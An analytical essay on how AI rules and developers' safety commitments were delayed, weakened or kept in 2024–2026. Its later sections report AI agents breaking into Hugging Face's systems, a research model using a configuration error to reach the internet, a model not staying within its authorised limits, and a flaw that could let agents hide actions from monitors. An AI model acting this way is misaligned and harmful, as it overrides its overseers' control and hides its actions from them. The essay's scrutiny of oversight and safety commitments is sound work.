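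An agency's chief AI officer can waive a protection for a particular system if the officer finds in writing that applying it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Production pressure could influence a decision made on the second ground. Suppose a benefits office has a backlog of 100,000 claims and an untested system that sorts them. Switching the system off would harm people by making them wait longer for money they need, but the office also has its own targets to meet, and the officer who grants the waiver works for the same agency.

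The waivers are better evidence of how this policy works in practice than agencies' claims to have complied. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office, so an auditor could compare the number of waivers with the number of high-impact systems. Many waivers for large systems already in use, and few for new ones, would fit Dewatripont and Maskin's model, which predicts that institutions drop a requirement once stopping a project becomes expensive.

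### Colorado's postponed law

Colorado passed a broad law in May 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses that use their systems would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those businesses would also have to assess the systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

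In August 2025 Colorado Governor Jared Polis called a special session, mainly to close a gap in the state budget, and legislators used it to try to rewrite the state's AI law. When talks between technology companies and consumer groups failed, legislators postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 instead.

The hardest dispute was over how much responsibility developers should bear when another business uses their system. This suggests that the postponement was partly about protecting private companies. There was also a real disagreement about who is best placed to prevent the harm, since a developer knows how its system works and an employer knows which applicants it rejected. Rivalry for public money may have played a part too, because there was a budget gap and the law would have imposed some costs on state bodies.

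The law then met opposition from outside the state. By early June 2026, xAI had challenged it in court and the US Justice Department had joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would also have temporarily overridden some state AI laws. Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies can't easily follow 50 different ones. This is a fair argument for replacing state laws, but suspending them before Congress has agreed on a replacement would leave people without protection.

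### Rules that arrived on time or became stricter

California did not postpone its law on frontier AI models, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. These duties are easier to start on time than Europe's rules for high-risk AI, because a developer can publish its framework without waiting for a technical standard.

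The EU's transparency duties also began on 2 August 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission had published guidelines to help companies meet them, and that a voluntary code on marking AI-made content was available. The EU kept to its date where the guidance was ready, which supports the official explanation for the high-risk delay.

Legislators limited the deferral of the marking rule. The Commission and Council proposed six extra months for systems already on sale, the parliamentary committees proposed three, and the final law gives four. The computer industry association had asked for a year. New systems received no extension, because their developers could build in the marking from the start.

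The US administration became somewhat stricter in the autumn. Its new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). This went further than the voluntary accord that the President had signed with six technology companies in September. In October the administration also reportedly dropped its request that American developers not give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to new models.

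A statement by a task force is less secure than a law, but Congress has been slower to act. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that a committee would not act on an AI safety bill before the November election. Senator Ted Cruz, who was negotiating the bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, said the two parties had not yet agreed on the text and that he was frustrated. A legislator might say this whether he was trying to reach a deal or avoid a vote, so the drafts each side rejected would be better evidence of what held the bill up.

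## AI developers' own commitments, tests and pauses

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so American developers decide most of what they test for and when to pause development. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which states the risks a company tests for and what it will do at certain thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds. The company also runs the programme that the framework may delay, judges whether it has complied, and can rewrite the framework. Unlike a legislature, which has to postpone a rule in public, it can fall short of its own commitments without telling anyone.

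### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team, called Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the work, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Researchers in this field need specialised chips for their experiments, and product teams want the same chips.

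OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI reviewed its allocation of computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews. The sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. The vice-president of research delivered the refusals, and the chief technology officer took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

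The arrangement resembles the Pentagon's urgent requests, which also had to compete between budget rounds for resources that other programmes held. Progress on alignment is also harder to measure than a product launch, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that the work that is harder to measure will be neglected.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never explained how it would count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had 100,000 chips then and a million later, 20% of the original number would be only 2% of the new total.

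According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That would break the promise if it meant 20% every year, but OpenAI could still keep it by July 2027 if it was free to provide most of the chips near the end. A team that had to wait three years for most of its chips would have had little chance of meeting OpenAI's stated goal of solving the problem in four.

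OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's article, but it answered five US senators who wrote to the company that summer. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, they asked how OpenAI was honouring the pledge or, if it was not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that the company said it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% over multiple years, so their question did not require it to give a percentage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that NDTV reproduces that the commitment covered "safety efforts across the entire company".

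The 2023 announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligent systems, and described work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models as separate. If OpenAI counts that work too, it can reach 20% much more easily than readers in 2023 would have expected.

Replying to Leike's criticism, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also argued on technical grounds for putting more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. Managers who doubted the team's approach would have had a reason to give it fewer chips, but Altman and Brockman did not give this as the reason for refusing particular requests.

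Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The company then told the senators it would not enforce such agreements. Readers can't tell how many of the six sources saw the refusals themselves and how many heard about them from colleagues.

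The sources also disagreed about when the chip shortage began, which affects the likely motive. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to dismiss Altman, whom the company soon reinstated. Another said that the shortage had existed from the start. A shortage that began in November would suggest internal politics, since the team had lost its most influential supporter, while one that existed from the start would better fit competition with products or doubt about the research. OpenAI's records of which team used which chips could help settle the question.

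### Less time for testing

Developers also decide how long to spend on pre-release evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut this period from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. A current tester called the change "reckless". City AM linked it to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, but a journalist's explanation is weaker evidence of motive than an internal schedule would be.

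A letter from Senator Grassley's office (2024) cites a Washington Post article in which several OpenAI employees said that the company had "squeezed" its safety procedures before an earlier launch, the release of GPT-4o. Two newspapers reported similar complaints nine months apart, which makes production pressure more plausible, although their reporters may have spoken to some of the same people.

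When a reporter asked about the shorter tests, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the revision no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A company can reduce the testing its framework requires by removing a risk from it, though it may still address that risk in another way.

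The number of days a company spends testing a model is a poor measure of how thorough the tests are. Suppose testers once took 26 weeks to check a model by hand, and software can now run the same checks in five days. The testing period has fallen by 97%, but the company has checked just as much. A model with only small changes may also need less testing than a new one.

Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model designed for long tasks failed in new ways when a limited group inside the company used it. The existing pre-release evaluations had not caught these failures, and running them faster would not have helped. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new evaluations.

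### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic withdrew this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports.

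Anthropic's old promise required a pause if safeguards were inadequate. Its new policy also makes a pause depend on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, which Anthropic judges for itself. If several companies have models of similar ability, none of them has such a lead, so the conditions for a pause may never arise.

When Anthropic changed its policy, it gave competition as its reason. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them. Because Anthropic said this at the time, there is little doubt that competition was among its reasons, though it may have had others that it did not state.

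The argument does not hold merely because a rival carries on. Suppose two companies are each ready to release a model with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the two risks are independent. If both release now, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If one waits until safeguards reduce its model's risk to 2%, that chance falls to about 12%, even if the other releases now.

The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the other company's risk from 10% to more than 17%. That could happen if customers moved to the less careful company and used its model for more dangerous work, or if the careful company fell so far behind that it could no longer develop safeguards for others to copy. Anthropic's argument depends on the size of these effects, which are hard to estimate. Every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

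The old promise may not have been believable. Like the bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, an AI company that has already spent heavily on training a system may lose more by stopping than by carrying on. If Anthropic would have broken the promise under pressure, withdrawing it at least gave the public a more accurate idea of what to expect. But employees and outsiders can hold a company to a written promise more easily than to a plan it can revise.

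### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, OpenAI slowed its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, early evidence suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber risk in the Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that a model at this level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-protected systems on its own.

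OpenAI paused several kinds of work for different lengths of time. Much of this work involved reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI stopped | What led to it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet through tools | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI soon restored a limited form, but many tasks were still waiting on 18 August |
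| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same | Until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | The same | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model gained limited access to the internet in September | 11 days, until 1 October |

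Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, other research, and work on customer products throughout August. It also reports that the company gave safety and alignment research priority when moving work to more secure systems. Two years earlier, former members of the Superalignment team had said that OpenAI put other work ahead of safety research.

The company said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out the training that OpenAI postponed, so it is a poor guide to what the pause cost.

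OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring of its models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If a company used 30% of its computing power on activity monitored this way, the monitoring would take another 6%. The 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023 was a different measure, a share of all the computing power it had secured.

Outsiders can't tell how far these measures delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. Axios reported on 7 August that the timing was unclear. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later (Axios, *Welcome to the AGI era*, 2026), 27 days after the first public warning. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

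To support the release, OpenAI cited improvements in its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident and run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. These are large improvements if the tests resemble real use. But OpenAI designed the second test and decided which results to publish, so outside evaluators would need to repeat the tests before anyone could rely heavily on the results.

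About three weeks after restarting its largest run, OpenAI had to stop training again because a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company said it had contained the incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

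Like the agency in the earlier example that had good reasons to wait, OpenAI paid for a test in September and acted on the result. The flaws the test found also showed that OpenAI's defences had been incomplete when it restarted the large run in August. That does not make the August decision careless, since nobody can find every flaw in advance, but a similar test might have revealed some of them sooner.

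### Releases and tests that did not go ahead

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The reported trigger was internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, rather than an incident involving that model. However, the September training pause was still under way and may have made managers more cautious. Shelving a release probably costs a company more than a short training pause, because customers have to wait and may go elsewhere.

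Anthropic acted more cautiously in the same months than its new policy required. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks) for several weeks.

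Between those two announcements, Anthropic said it did not need a wider pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic stopped only the riskiest parts of its training. That may have been the better choice, since a company doesn't have to stop everything if it can identify the dangerous part of its work, but it depends on the company identifying that part correctly.

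Stopping evaluations is also different from stopping training. A developer has good reason to halt evaluations that can cause harm, as these did, until someone fixes the setup. But a long halt would leave the developer knowing less about its models while it continued to train them. The value of Anthropic's caution therefore depends partly on how soon it replaced the evaluations and what it released in the meantime.

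### Safeguards before and after an incident

Much of the safety work of summer 2026 came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI admitted that before the Hugging Face incident it had not monitored every training run or internal use of its models that involved tools, and had concentrated on the activities it considered most dangerous. That is a sensible use of limited resources, particularly when monitoring is expensive, but the break-in showed that some of the unmonitored activity also needed watching. The admission is fairly credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI.

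The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the problem began two months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, when models in training learned to exploit their surroundings. If people at OpenAI recognised the danger then, they had time to strengthen the safeguards before the break-in. But the group has campaigned against OpenAI's corporate restructuring, and its account may be influenced by hindsight. Messages from those two months would show what staff understood and whether anyone proposed stopping.

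In some cases, OpenAI also acted before an incident. It slowed the development of Astra, which had no part in the break-in, because of what tests suggested the model might be able to do. The reported decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was also a response to test results. It is impossible to know whether managers would have responded as strongly to either result if they had not just dealt with a break-in. People who study near misses would expect an actual failure to have more effect than a warning.

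Companies and journalists have cited competition more often to explain weakened commitments than to explain resumed work. Anthropic cited it when it changed its policy, and journalists cited it when OpenAI shortened its tests. In its posts of 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI did not mention any rival's schedule and said it restarted its largest run once new safety and security requirements were in place. A company has an obvious interest in giving that explanation. Axios noted in August that both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them reason both to release models quickly and to avoid another incident.

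### What outside reviewers could check

Nearly everything known about the pauses comes from the companies. They decide what counts as a pause, when it begins, and which figures to publish. When a company reports that it has fixed a fault, readers usually can't check whether it has.

Outside reviewers can add to an AI developer's own tests. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that their pilot review of OpenAI earlier in 2026 had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

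The next day, OpenAI published its own account of the September tests, saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The two accounts do not contradict each other, since they may concern different periods and OpenAI's wording does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. But someone who read only OpenAI's account would have been more reassured than someone who read both.

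By late October, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. A company concerned only with its image might have kept this to itself. However, some of the organisations might have discovered the activity themselves, so disclosure may have been safer for OpenAI too.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Altman said that month that OpenAI would match the commitment. The METR and Redwood pilot may predate Altman's promise, so it can't show whether OpenAI has kept it. Useful evidence would include what the evaluators can see, whether they can publish without permission, and whether they can return to check fixes.

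### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary, like the testing scheme Trump postponed in May and approved in June. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the four layers of control the companies accepted.

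1. They will monitor their models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor will assess the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of each company's board will review the audits and enforce repairs.

The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this reliance on "self-policing" with the June order.

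The companies did not agree on dates for the main steps until 3 December, about nine weeks after signing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), by 31 December they are to form the internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. Because these deadlines were still ahead on 3 December, a lack of auditors or committees at that point was not evidence of delay.

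The companies can hire their auditors a month before they adopt the minimum standards that the auditors will judge the controls against. The auditors could use that month to help write the standards. They would then be less independent, because they would be checking controls against rules they had helped to design.

Each company will also hire its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient, as critics of financial auditing have long argued. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to what the headline calls a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells such audits and might gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is a good one. The Pentagon's testing office avoids part of the problem because the armed services whose test plans it must approve do not choose or pay it.

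A board committee does not guarantee safety either. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Not For Private Gain* says the committee supposedly has the power to halt a model's release, but the break-in began during testing, before any decision about a release. Such a committee can also act only on what managers and auditors report to it.

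Government investigators may learn more than auditors the companies hire. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. Internal schedules and messages could show whether managers shortened a test to meet a launch date. Companies are unlikely to admit this in their own posts, and an anonymous employee can't prove it. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report would be due around the time of the board committees' first meetings.
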